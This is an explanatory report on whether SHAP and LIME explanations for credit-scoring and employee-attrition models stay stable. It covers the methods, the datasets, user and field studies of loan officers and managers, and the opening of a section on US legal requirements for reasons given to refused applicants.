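# Reliable explanations in credit scoring and employee attrition prediction: the case for stability checks before deployment

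## How do credit and attrition models score people, and where do the reasons come from?

Credit scoring uses a person's financial record to estimate how likely they are to fail to repay a loan. Lenders use the estimate to accept or refuse applications and to set loan terms. Employee attrition prediction uses the same kind of statistics to estimate which employees are likely to quit. In both cases, a model takes facts about one person, called features, such as income, length of credit history or overtime, and returns a probability.

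A lender in the United States must give the principal reasons for refusing credit, and a manager who learns that an employee has a 30 percent chance of leaving will want to know why. Lenders and employers therefore often pair a scoring model with a tool that lists reasons, and applicants, loan officers and managers act on the list. Acting on it makes sense only if the list would stay much the same after an income figure was slightly rounded or the model was routinely retrained. Researchers can measure this stability, and their results depend a good deal on how the list was produced.

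### A loan applicant and a scorecard

Consumer lenders have traditionally used scorecards, which assign points to each fact about an applicant and add them up. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, describe scorecards as still widely deployed and build two from Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. The builder divides each feature into intervals and replaces each interval with its weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the share of all good payers who fall into the interval to the share of all defaulters who do. Borrowers with a monthly income between 2,692 and 4,000 default 9.1 percent of the time, which gives a weight of −0.34. Those with 9,900 or more default 4.4 percent of the time, which gives a weight of 0.45. A logistic regression then determines how much each feature counts, modeling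 the logarithm of the odds of repayment as a weighted sum of these values. Finally, the builder rescales the result into whole points, and Poretschkin and Naeven chose a scale on which 20 extra points double the odds of repayment.

Take an applicant who earns 4,000 a month and once paid a bill between 30 and 59 days late. Set her beside an accepted applicant who earns 8,000 and has no such late payment. On these two features, Poretschkin and Naeven's points are:

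| Feature | Refused applicant | Points | Accepted applicant | Points | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 4,000 | −3 | 8,000 | 3 | 6 |
| Payments 30–59 days late | 1 | −13 | 0 | 8 | 21 |

Her total shortfall is 27 points, which makes her odds of repayment about two and a half times worse. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, by Nair, Feng and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo (2022), describes how a lender decides and explains its decision. The lender picks a threshold, accepts applicants whose probability of default is at or below it and declines the others, though a person guided by the model may make the final decision. When the model only adds up points, the lender can explain a decline by subtracting the applicant's points for each factor from those of an accepted applicant (the reference case). Here, late payments account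 for 21 points of the shortfall and income for 6, so the lender names late payments first. Anyone who has the table can check this by hand, but the answer depends on which reference case the lender uses.

A scorecard is simple because it scores each feature separately, but this prevents it from accounting for interactions between features. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, describe a person who uses 85 percent of her available credit. A scorecard assigns that figure the same weight of evidence whether she has a fifteen-year record with no late payments or a two-year record with several recent ones. A lender who thinks heavy borrowing means different things in those two situations needs a model in which features interact, but can then no longer read the reasons for a score off a table. Nair and colleagues show the difficulty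 with a linear formula that has one extra term, the product of two features. Because that term depends on both features, explaining a score requires a rule for dividing the term between them.

### An employee and two hundred trees

Tree ensembles are a common way to let features interact, and they are used to score both employees and borrowers. The best-known public attrition dataset comes from IBM. *Job attrition*, from tidymodels, a family of packages for the statistics language R, shows that the dataset's first record is of a 41-year-old who left. This employee worked overtime, earned 5,993 a month, had no stock options, and was in the lowest of four categories for work-life balance.

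A decision tree sorts such a record by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person works overtime or whether monthly income is below a certain amount. Each path ends in a leaf, and the estimate is the share of past records in that leaf that belong to people who left. A random forest grows many trees on different random samples of the data and averages them. A boosted model builds its trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained both kinds of model on credit and attrition data. One of their boosted models has 200 trees, each up to five questions deep. A tree of that depth can have up to 32 leaves, so an employee's score is the sum of 200 numbers, one from each tree, out of a possible 6,400. All of these numbers can be inspected, but reading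 them would do little to explain the score.

Suppose the ensemble puts this employee's chance of leaving at 0.30, and the personnel department reviews everyone above 0.25. The reasons must now come from a separate tool, which runs the model repeatedly on altered versions of the employee's record and infers from the results which features mattered. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) remind regulators in *Explaining Explainability*, a white paper on credit scoring, that these after-the-fact explanations remain approximations. Two such tools, SHAP and LIME, dominate research on credit and attrition models.

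### SHAP: dividing the score among the features

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses a rule from cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for dividing joint winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. In SHAP, the players are features, and the winnings are the difference between a person's score and a base value, usually the average score. Each feature's share of that difference is its attribution.

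Imagine that the attrition model uses only two features: overtime (A) and the lack of stock options (B). With neither feature known, the estimated risk is 0.10. With A alone it is 0.20, with B alone 0.16, and with both 0.30. There are 0.20 units of extra risk to divide. Adding A first raises the risk by 0.10, but adding it after B raises it by 0.14, so the contribution of overtime depends on the order. SHAP averages over all orders. In general the attribution of feature *i* is

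$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of features that leaves out *i*, and *f(S)* is the model's output when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two features there are two orders, each with a weight of one half:

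$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.20-0.10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.30-0.16) = 0.12$$

$$\phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.16-0.10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.30-0.20) = 0.08$$

The two attributions add up to 0.20, the difference between 0.10 and 0.30. On their own, the features add 0.10 and 0.06. The remaining 0.04 appears only when they occur together, and SHAP gives half of it to each. This even split is a convention for treating players in a game fairly and isn't based on how employees decide to leave.

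Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only additive division that meets three conditions. The attributions must add up to the score. An absent feature must receive an attribution of zero. If the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same regardless of the other features, its attribution must not fall. The theorem does not settle what it means for a feature to be "unknown", since most models cannot run with a blank field. Lundberg and Lee fill the blanks by averaging the model's output over values from other records, and the choice of those records affects the attributions.

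SHAP values are also hard to compute because the number of groups doubles with each added feature, passing one million with twenty features. Văduva and colleagues could compute exact values for tree ensembles with a program that exploits the structure of the trees, but for other models SHAP has to estimate the values from a sample of groups.

A SHAP value is the share of the score credited to the value a person actually has for a feature, given everything else in the record. Bauer and colleagues point out that a positive SHAP value does not mean that raising the feature would raise the score.

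### LIME: fitting a line around one person

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) had proposed a different approach, LIME, a year earlier. LIME uses only the complex model's inputs and outputs, and fits a simple formula to the outputs for cases similar to one person's. It makes up many such cases (5,000 in one of the paper's timings) by randomly altering the person's features, and runs the model on each. It then weights these cases by their closeness to the real one, using $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where *D* is the distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Then it selects a small number *K* of features and fits a straight-line formula to the weighted results, using the slopes as the explanation.

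Written as one expression, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

The first term measures how badly *g* reproduces the complex model *f* near the person *x*, with $\pi_x$ weighting points by their closeness to *x*. The second term penalizes complexity. In Ribeiro and colleagues' version, this penalty rules out any formula with more than *K* features.

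In the overtime example, which has only four cases, the real case could get a weight of 1, the two cases that differ from it in one feature ½ each, and the case that differs in both ¼. The best-fitting line would then have a slope of about 0.127 for overtime and 0.087 for the lack of stock options, compared with SHAP values of 0.12 and 0.08. For this employee, the line would predict 0.296, compared with the model's 0.30. Equal weights would make the slopes match the SHAP values, so the whole difference comes from the analyst's choice of weights. Lundberg and Lee show more generally that one particular weighting makes LIME's regression reproduce SHAP values exactly, and that LIME's usual settings don't use that weighting.

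Nair and colleagues see a more basic problem with refused loans. The lender compares a refused applicant with an accepted one, but the two may be far apart, and a line that fits well near one can be badly wrong at the other.

### From attributions to a short list

Each tool outputs perhaps twenty or thirty numbers. Someone has to turn them into three or four reasons for a letter to an applicant or a note to a manager, and that step has its own rules.

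Even the ranking of features becomes unreliable when they overlap. Suppose the personnel file records overtime twice, once from the time clock and once from payroll, so that either entry can be worked out from the other. SHAP now divides the same 0.20 among three features. Each overtime entry receives about 0.057, while the lack of stock options receives 0.087 and moves to the top of the list, even though the employee and the estimated risk are unchanged.

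*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a remedy from Nair and colleagues. Related features, such as several measures of credit history, are combined into factors that each correspond to a reason an applicant could understand, and the lender then names the factors with the largest contributions. In the overtime example, treating the two entries as a single feature from the start restores 0.12 and 0.08. Adding up their separate attributions of 0.057 afterwards gives only about 0.113. Sudjianto and Burakov state the general rule that a group's own share need not equal the sum of its members' shares, so a lender cannot simply add up the output of standard SHAP software.

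But grouping features loses detail. Sudjianto and Burakov put a card's limit, its balance and the percentage in use into one group, because any two of these determine the third. If that group is the leading reason, the attribution doesn't show whether the problem is a high balance or a low limit. This distinction matters to applicants because they can pay down a balance, while the limit is mostly up to the bank.

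The next step is to choose which features to report. Bauer and colleagues describe an invented applicant, Alice, whose score of 720 is 70 points above the average of 650. High income adds 30 points, the absence of late payments 25, a low ratio of debt to income 20 and a long credit history 10, while a recently opened account subtracts 10 and heavy use of credit subtracts 5. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) contains a template in which a language model describes, in prose, the three features with the largest absolute SHAP values. For Alice, that rule keeps three favourable features worth 75 points, more than the whole 70-point gap, and drops both features that lowered her score. If the lender had required 730 and refused her, she would have needed to know about those two. A refusal notice for Alice would therefore have to sort the features by direction first and then by size.

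Whatever the rule, the final list leaves out how large the contributions were and how close other factors came to being included, so the reader of the letter cannot tell how easily the list could have changed. When the fourth and fifth attributions are 0.031 and 0.030, a shift of 0.002 is enough to change which reasons the letter names, while a list with wide gaps would stay the same under much larger shifts.

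### Stability and faithfulness

Whether such a list deserves trust depends partly on its stability and faithfulness. *Stability* is how little an explanation changes when the case, the data or the model changes only in ways that should not matter. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did with a case. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for local faithfulness, meaning that the explanation matches the model's behaviour on cases similar to that of the person concerned. Testing stability involves comparing explanations with each other, while testing faithfulness involves comparing an explanation with the model. For example, a tool that put income first for every applicant would be perfectly stable but unfaithful for most of them.

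Defining stability requires someone to judge which changes "should not matter". A rounding error in reported income clearly should not affect the reasons, but a real pay cut should.

### German Credit and IBM HR Attrition

Much of the published evidence on these questions comes from two small public datasets, and both have peculiarities that affect how well the results generalize.

The German Credit dataset covers 1,000 loan applicants, 300 of them bad risks, and describes each with 20 features. The version in general use, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), includes a cost table in which accepting a bad risk costs five times as much as refusing a good one. For an applicant with default probability *p*, accepting has an expected cost of 5*p* and refusing has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, so the cut-off for refusal is a default probability of one sixth.

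The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected edition, adds background missing from the older one. The loans date from 1973 to 1975, and one feature is whether the applicant had a telephone landline. Bad credits were heavily oversampled, so the 30 percent figure is a poor guide to how often borrowers defaulted. The older version's documentation also has severe errors in its codes. For example, it lists single men separately from women who are or were married, but the corrected edition shows that both groups share one code, so an applicant's sex can't be recovered from the data. Wrong labels don't matter in an experiment that measures how far attributions move, but they can mislead anyone who reads the resulting reasons as statements about borrowers.

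Of the 1,470 records in the IBM HR Attrition data, 237 (16.1 percent) are for employees who left. When the outcome to be predicted is rare, as it is here, the data has *class imbalance*. Ordinary credit data is also imbalanced, often more so; about 6.7 percent of borrowers defaulted in the records on which Poretschkin and Naeven trained their scorecards. Imbalance makes accuracy misleading. A rule that predicts "stays" for every IBM employee is right 83.9 percent of the time. Văduva and colleagues' random forest was right 83.7 percent of the time, but its F1 score was 0.172. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged employees who do leave with the share of leavers whom the model flags.) The forest missed most of the leavers, so even a faithful explanation of its scores would describe a model of little use to a manager. A common response to imbalance is SMOTE, which adds artificial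 examples of the rare outcome to the training data. It raised the forest's F1 to only 0.333.

The tidymodels documentation quotes IBM's description of this dataset: "This is a fictional data set created by IBM data scientists." The dataset card *retainiq data* also describes the records as synthetic, with one row for each fictional employee. The first record shows signs of this, since the 41-year-old's hourly rate of 94, daily rate of 1,102 and monthly rate of 19,479 all fail to fit a monthly income of 5,993.

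Experiments on invented records can show that a given model and explanation tool produce unstable reasons, because that is a property of the software, but they cannot show that overtime makes employees quit or how large the errors are in a real personnel system. The amount of instability may also differ in a real payroll, where hourly, daily and monthly pay are tightly linked. The duplicate overtime entry showed how strongly such links can rearrange attributions. An employer who wants to know how stable the reasons would be for its own staff has to run the test on its own records.

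## Who acts on the reasons, and what would unstable ones look like to them?

The harm an unstable list of reasons can do depends on who reads it. A data scientist who doubts an attribution can run the tool again, but applicants, loan officers and line managers usually get one list and act on it. In lending, the score has mostly settled the decision before anyone reads the reasons. An employer uses the score only to identify employees who may leave, and uses the reasons to help decide what to do.

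### What lenders and applicants do with reasons

A loan officer who receives a model's recommendation can accept it, override it or ask the applicant for documents first. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which presents a toolkit of explanation methods, distinguishes the officer's needs from the applicant's. The officer wants to check that the recommendation is justified, for example by looking at similar people whose loans the bank approved, while a refused applicant wants to know why they were refused. *Out of Balance?*, a study of loans to micro-entrepreneurs, examines company guidelines that use the risk score to decide how closely to screen an applicant, either by video call or in a face-to-face meeting.

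*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the officer's work at a lender that serves small business owners in the Chinese province of Zhejiang. The lender's AI system uses more than 20,000 variables to produce a report recommending approval or denial, an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company then randomly assigns the application to an officer, who meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes, asks for clarification where necessary, makes the final decision and must write down the rationale. Chen and colleagues mention no list of features in the AI's report, so these officers apparently have to supply the reasons themselves.

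Other banks have begun to automate that step too. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks now use AI to rate borrowers and draft loan memos, and that many of these banks have not updated their internal rules to match. A loan memo gives the reasons for or against a loan, so a reason drafted by AI can end up in the file without an officer having worked it out.

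A refused applicant has fewer options. She can correct an error in her record, change her behaviour (such as by paying down a card), try another lender or wait. Which of these makes sense depends on the first reason in the letter, if she can interpret it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that explanations limited to technical details don't give a credit applicant knowledge she can act on, and cites evidence that people shown LIME and SHAP output were unsure how to interpret it. It's also unclear whether refused applicants want ranked lists. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) compared three formats, including importance rankings and counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the outcome. People preferred rankings to counterfactuals for approved loans, but showed no significant preference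 for any format for refusals.

### What managers do with reasons

A manager who sees that an employee is likely to quit can offer more money, change the person's hours or talk to them. A personnel department can look at the reasons across the whole workforce and set policy, such as a cap on overtime. These actions assume that changing the factors given as reasons will make people less likely to quit. In UNLEASH's *Ask The Analyst* (2026), Rebecca Wettemann of the research firm Valoir recommends pairing each warning with "driver-level context", such as pay or a dysfunctional manager, so that managers know what to address. *Mitigating Attrition* (2025), which proposes an attrition model, makes the same assumption when it presents SHAP values as a way to understand the drivers of attrition and develop targeted retention strategies.

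SHAP values show how much each feature contributed to a score, but not whether acting on the top feature would keep anyone from leaving. Similarly, Nicole Roberts of 3Sixty Insights says in the same UNLEASH article that a high score shows a manager where to look, but not why the employee is at risk or which action would help.

Lenders and managers therefore need different things from a reason. A lender's reason is adequate if it accurately states what counted against the applicant, even if she can't change it. A manager has little use for an accurate reason if nobody can change the feature it names, and may do harm by acting on an inaccurate one.

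SHRM, a professional association for personnel managers, collected examples of such damage in a 2020 article, *The Dangers of Using Predictive Analytics to Gauge Employee Flight Risk*. Ben Eubanks, an analyst, warned that managers may withhold training from people whom the model flags, although opportunities to grow are a major reason for staying. Another analyst, George LaRocque, described an employee whose commute grows by 30 minutes when he moves in with a relative during a difficult time. A manager who sees "commute" at the top of the list of reasons may offer him a parking space when he is coping with a family crisis.

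In the SHRM article, Helen Poitevin of the advisory firm Gartner recommended that companies report only aggregated risks and never name individuals. This protects employees, but it only partly protects against unstable reasons. Random changes in individuals' lists of reasons tend to cancel out over a few hundred people. But if retraining the model shifts importance from overtime to pay for everyone at once, the aggregate shifts too, and the company may drop its overtime cap in favour of a general raise.

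### Two invented cases

The applicant and employee below are invented, and so are their numbers. The applicant's attributions add up to the difference between her default risk and an average of 0.10, and the employee's add up to the difference between his risk of leaving and an average of 0.16.

| Person | Feature | Attribution before | Attribution after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Card utilization | 0.09 | 0.05 |
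| | Length of credit history | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| | Income | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| | Everything else | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| | *Default risk* | *0.31* | *0.31* |
| Employee | Overtime | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| | Pay | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| | Everything else | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| | *Risk of leaving* | *0.62* | *0.62* |

A loan applicant's file lists her monthly income as $3,000. The lender refuses anyone whose default risk is above 0.20, and its letter to her gives card utilization as the first reason, meaning she uses too much of her credit limit. She takes $2,500 out of her savings to pay down the card. A week later, a clerk notices that her payslip shows $3,060, corrects the income by 2 percent and runs the application again. The risk is still 0.31 and the lender still refuses her, but the first reason is now length of credit history. If the first letter had given that reason, she would probably have kept her savings,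 because only time can lengthen a credit history.

The loan officer would also have acted differently, naturally asking for a recent card statement if card utilization was the top reason, or for proof of older accounts, perhaps from another country or under a former name, if the top reason was length of history. But an auditor who compared only the decisions before and after the correction would find nothing wrong, because the lender refused her both times.

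The employee is a technician who works about ten hours of overtime a week and is tired of it. In January, his manager's report gives his risk of leaving as 0.62, with overtime as the first reason. The manager is busy and puts it off. In April, the company retrains the model on the latest quarter's records. The new report still shows 0.62, but pay is now the first reason. The manager gets him a raise of $5,000 a year, but the technician resigns in July because of the overtime.

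Both versions of the model correctly predicted that he was likely to leave. Pay could just as easily have been his real grievance and the January report the misleading one, and no one could tell from the switch alone which explanation was right. But a manager who knew about the switch would have had good reason to ask him before spending the money.

These cases also differ in who bears the cost. If the applicant empties her savings account for no benefit, the lender loses nothing and may never hear about it. The employer pays for the ineffective raise itself and eventually sees the employee resign, though it may conclude that the raise was too small.

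### Signs that a user could notice

Every visible sign of instability requires two lists of reasons for the same person.

| What happened between the two lists | What the user sees | Who might have both lists |
|---|---|---|
| Someone made a trivial correction | A 2 percent change in income puts a new reason first | An applicant who gets a revised letter |
| Someone ran the tool again on the same record and model | The order changes for no apparent reason | An officer who reopens a file |
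| The lender or employer updated the model | The score is the same but the first reason is new | A manager who kept last quarter's report |
| A second tool explained the same score | SHAP puts overtime first and LIME puts pay first | A team whose software displays both |
| Any of the above | "Income raised the risk" becomes "income lowered the risk" | Anyone in the rows above |

A change of direction is the most serious kind of instability. If two reasons swap ranks, both may still be on the list, and an applicant who works on both will lose little. But if a reason's direction flips, the feature she was trying to improve turns out to have already been in her favour.

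Unstable reasons can have different causes. For example, some tools draw random samples and so return slightly different numbers on every run, and two equally accurate models may rely on different features. A user can't tell from the lists of reasons alone which cause is responsible.

Some changes in the reasons are appropriate. If the applicant pays off her card, card utilization should drop down the list, and if the technician stops working overtime, overtime should drop too. An explanation that stayed the same after such a change would be wrong. Văduva and colleagues give examples in which the record changes but the person's situation doesn't: a reported income off by a few percent because of rounding, a count of credit inquiries that lags by one, or a length of service that varies by a few months with the reporting date.

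A swap between two reasons can also be harmless when their attributions are almost the same size, because the list should have presented them as equal. The invented applicant's top two reasons were 0.04 apart and the technician's were 0.12 apart, so neither pair was a near tie. Where a swap falls in the ranking also matters. Văduva and colleagues consider a swap between the 14th and 15th most important features inconsequential, but they say a new top feature fundamentally changes how a business interprets the prediction.

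A user who notices that the reasons have changed can first check whether anything real changed in the record, and then how far apart the top reasons were in importance. A letter that only lists the reasons doesn't allow the second check.

### Why most users see only one list

An applicant gets one letter. If she applies again six months later, her balances, her income and the age of her accounts will have changed. If the second letter gives different reasons, she'll have no way to tell whether those changes or an unstable explanation produced the difference. Loan officers handle many cases and rarely see one twice. The officers in Chen and colleagues' sample approved an average of 792 loans each in 2024, or about three per working day. Because the company assigned applications at random among its officers, a resubmitted application would probably have gone to a different officer.

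Managers are better placed to notice unstable reasons, since they see the same employees from one quarter to the next. But if a dashboard shows only the current reasons, each update removes the evidence. If the reason listed for a technician changes from hours to pay, even a manager who remembers the old one can easily conclude that he has changed his mind, when nothing about him is different.

### How lay people react when reasons change

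The experiment closest to these invented cases is in *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023). Participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, made a series of judgements with help from an AI model, which was updated halfway through. Every group saw the same explanations before the update, but how closely the new explanations resembled the old ones varied by group. The model's recommendations were the same for every group in both halves, so only the explanations could account for any difference between groups.

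In one experiment, participants judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, which few of them knew much about. In another, participants predicted the risk that borrowers would default, and most people have some idea of what should affect that risk. Wang and Yin ran two versions of the loan task. In one, the old model's reasons clashed with common knowledge and the changed reasons fitted it better, while in the other the old reasons made sense and the changed ones made less sense.

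Participants noticed the changes in both experiments, but Wang and Yin found no reliable evidence that the changes affected how often people followed the model's advice. In the loan task, stated trust and satisfaction did change, depending on how well the new reasons fitted what participants already believed. This is worrying if we rely on users to catch unstable reasons by themselves. A new reason may increase trust if it sounds plausible, as pay does when the model predicts that a technician will quit.

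This result should be applied with caution. The recommendations never changed, so people who kept following them were not necessarily making a mistake. Wang and Yin also measured whether people accepted the advice, but the technician's manager accepted the prediction both times and made a mistake in choosing the remedy. They acknowledge that their explanations and updates were simplified, which made the changes explicit. Changes in a cluttered dashboard are probably harder to spot.

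People also tend to assume that an update is an improvement. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had participants correct the behaviour of a software agent that collects coloured balls and avoids lava in a small grid world. After each of five rounds of corrections, the system proposed a new version of the agent. The researchers told participants that an update could make the agent worse. Some participants saw the old and new versions side by side on the board where they had given their corrections, some on a random board, and some on a board chosen to make the two versions' scores differ as much as possible. A control group got only a notice of the update. The board with the largest difference significantly helped participants recognize whether an update had made the agent better or worse, and reduced their bias towards assuming that their feedback had helped.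 Personnel decisions are very different from a grid world, but a dashboard could easily use the same remedy by showing last quarter's reasons next to this quarter's for the employees whose reasons changed most.

When people do see two conflicting explanations, they usually become more careful. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) asked participants to identify deceptive reviews with a model's help. Those who saw one explanation supporting the model's prediction and another opposing it relied on wrong predictions significantly less than those who saw only the supporting one, and they reported less trust in the model. That caution would be useful in a case like the technician's.

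But not everyone reacts this way. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), some participants who received conflicting explanations examined both for inconsistencies, while others used them to confirm what they already thought. A manager who believes that people leave for money could likewise use two conflicting reports to confirm that belief.

Experts may be less forgiving of inconsistent explanations. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) showed learning-science experts pairs of explanations that differed slightly, pairs that differed a lot, and pairs with different predictions. Their trust in the models fell as the differences grew, and it fell considerably when the explanations were very different. Those explanations also differed in how easy their reasons were to act on, so inconsistency may not account for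 the whole drop. The experts were more accepting of disagreement between human teaching assistants, even when the assistants gave the same explanations as the models.

This assumes that people read the explanations and can tell good ones from bad, and there is evidence against both. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) failed an attention check placed inside the explanation. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people guessed ages from photographs of faces with a model's help. They rated how reasonable its explanations seemed on a seven-point scale, and good explanations averaged 5.37, spurious ones 5.05 and random ones 4.71. The faulty explanations did not significantly reduce trust in the model's predictions. If people accept a random explanation at first sight, they are unlikely to suspect a single unstable one, which may look entirely sensible.

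Loan approval has become a common task in experiments on AI explanations. Participants in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) judge an application on eleven features and may revise their answer after seeing the AI's advice and explanation. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) assigns each person to one of six conditions, from no AI at all to several types of explanation, for eight practice applications and eight that count. These designs can show how an explanation affects a decision, but they don't test what people do when the reasons given for the same application change. The participants are also rarely professionals. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on how people rely on AI advice, found that studies mostly use crowd workers.

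### What real lenders do with inconsistent reasons

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) provides better evidence, from working loan evaluators, on a related kind of inconsistency. In its field experiment, human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The four scenarios varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. The joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone. Evaluators disagreed with the algorithm more when it contradicted itself, and these contradictions helped them disagree at the right time.

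Tian Lu explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually sensible and disagreeing too often made decisions worse. Evaluators who saw the algorithm's rationale did not override it substantially more often, but they chose better which cases to override because they could see when the highlighted factors did not fit together. As a result, they wrongly rejected fewer qualified borrowers without approving significantly more risky ones.

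These contradictions occurred within a single explanation, where an evaluator could easily see them. The experiment did not test reasons that change from one run to the next, but it suggests why such changes might matter to a loan officer, since evaluators evidently used the rationale as a clue to whether the score was wrong. If an unstable tool includes a contradiction in one run and omits it in the next, the officer's decision to override the score could depend on which run she saw. This is an inference, and no published experiment appears to have tested it with real loan officers.

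Professionals also need enough other information to use a reason. *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a two-stage field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators added nothing to the machine's decisions when they had only a large volume of information or only the machine's explanations. With both, they significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine alone. They connected the features in the explanation with overlooked ones, which let them correct some of the machine's mistakes. An explanation that ranked a different feature first might well lead evaluators to reason differently.

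Officers who override a model without any list of reasons have a mixed record. Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 loans approved by 24 officers and compared each officer's terms with those the AI had recommended:

| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term of credit line (months) | 16.58 | 24.62 |
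| Profit (yuan) | 12,109 | 13,153 |

The profit under the AI's terms is an estimate, because nobody can observe what a borrower would have done with a different loan. By that estimate, the officers increased average profit, but their intervention lowered the value of about 43 percent of the loans. They did better when they used information that is difficult to put into a database, such as a borrower's business prospects or support from family, and worse when they asked for hard data that the AI had already processed. Chen and colleagues interpret those requests as a sign of distrust in the algorithm. An unstable reason could lead an officer to make such a request, for instance for card statements whose contents the model already had.

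Earlier research supports this. According to Chen and colleagues, Liu (2022), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, found that loan officers use fewer pieces of hard information than a machine-learning model does and put more emphasis on salient signals. The top line of a ranked list is highly salient. Lenders may still have good reason to keep the officers' discretion. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, randomly gave half of a large group of lenders a slider to adjust a machine-generated credit score, and Chen and colleagues report that the extra discretion was associated with a greater reduction in credit risk.

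Some decision-makers prefer not to look at the reasons at all, so they would not notice if the reasons changed. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. When their bonus depended on repayment, they sought out the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations. According to Altiorem's summary of the study, *Preference for explainable AI*, avoidance was 8.8 percentage points higher than among participants on a fixed bonus. The explanations could reveal that the AI had penalized borrowers for being female or non-White, and the avoidance faded when Chan hid the demographic data or presented the explanations as purely financial. Participants seemed not to want to know about discrimination they might profit from. In a second experiment, people also undervalued explanations that would have made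 their decisions more accurate.

### How employers use attrition scores

Employers use these models, but most of the public evidence comes from the companies that build or sell them. Global HR Community's *Flight risk at IBM* describes a tool that predicts which employees will leave and prescribes actions for their managers. It credits the investment with $300 million over four years and a 25 percent fall in turnover in critical roles. It also repeats a statement by Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, that the company could predict with 95 percent accuracy who was likely to leave within six months. As with the IBM HR Attrition data, high accuracy is weak evidence that a model is useful when most employees stay. Poitevin, the Gartner analyst, told SHRM she was sceptical of vendors' claims of 90 percent or more and considered 70 or 80 percent a more realistic aim.

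Prodoscore sells software that tracks employees' activity. Its *Predicting Employee Turnover* covers 6,574 active employees at 90 companies in June 2026 and classes 707 of them as high risk because their estimated chance of leaving was in the top tenth at their company. Prodoscore compared this group with their colleagues on 14 measures of behaviour, such as when they started work and how much email they sent, and concluded that the biggest apparent signals were "largely an illusion". A manager who had acted on one of those signals would have been trying to fix a problem that didn't exist.

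None of these accounts records what managers did with the reasons for an individual score or whether it helped. The UNLEASH analysts recommend that employers track which interventions work, and one of them, Cheney Hamilton of Bloor Research, doubts that many interventions do. She thinks even employees who are persuaded to stay tend to leave within six to twelve months. She cites no study for this, but if she is right, an employer could mistake a short delay for a successful intervention and keep trusting the reason that prompted it.

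No published experiment appears to have given real managers attrition reasons, stable or unstable, and had them choose what to do. The nearest one with personnel professionals is about hiring. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés to test his prediction that people put in less effort as the AI helping them gets better. If that holds for managers, they could scrutinize an accurate attrition model's reasons less than a poor model's.

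## What does the law require of the reasons people are given?

The invented loan applicant, whose first reason changed after a 2 percent correction to her income, would have a legal right to reasons in both the United States and the European Union. The technician who got a raise when he wanted fewer hours would probably have no such right in the United States and only a weak claim in the European Union. Where a right exists, the reasons must be specific, accurate or meaningful. No statute or judgment requires them to be stable, so whether giving an unstable reason breaks the law depends on what those three terms mean.

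### Refused credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending and gives refused applicants the right to know why. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through Regulation B, which covers notices in section 1002.9. Under the CFPB's official commentary on that section, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them.

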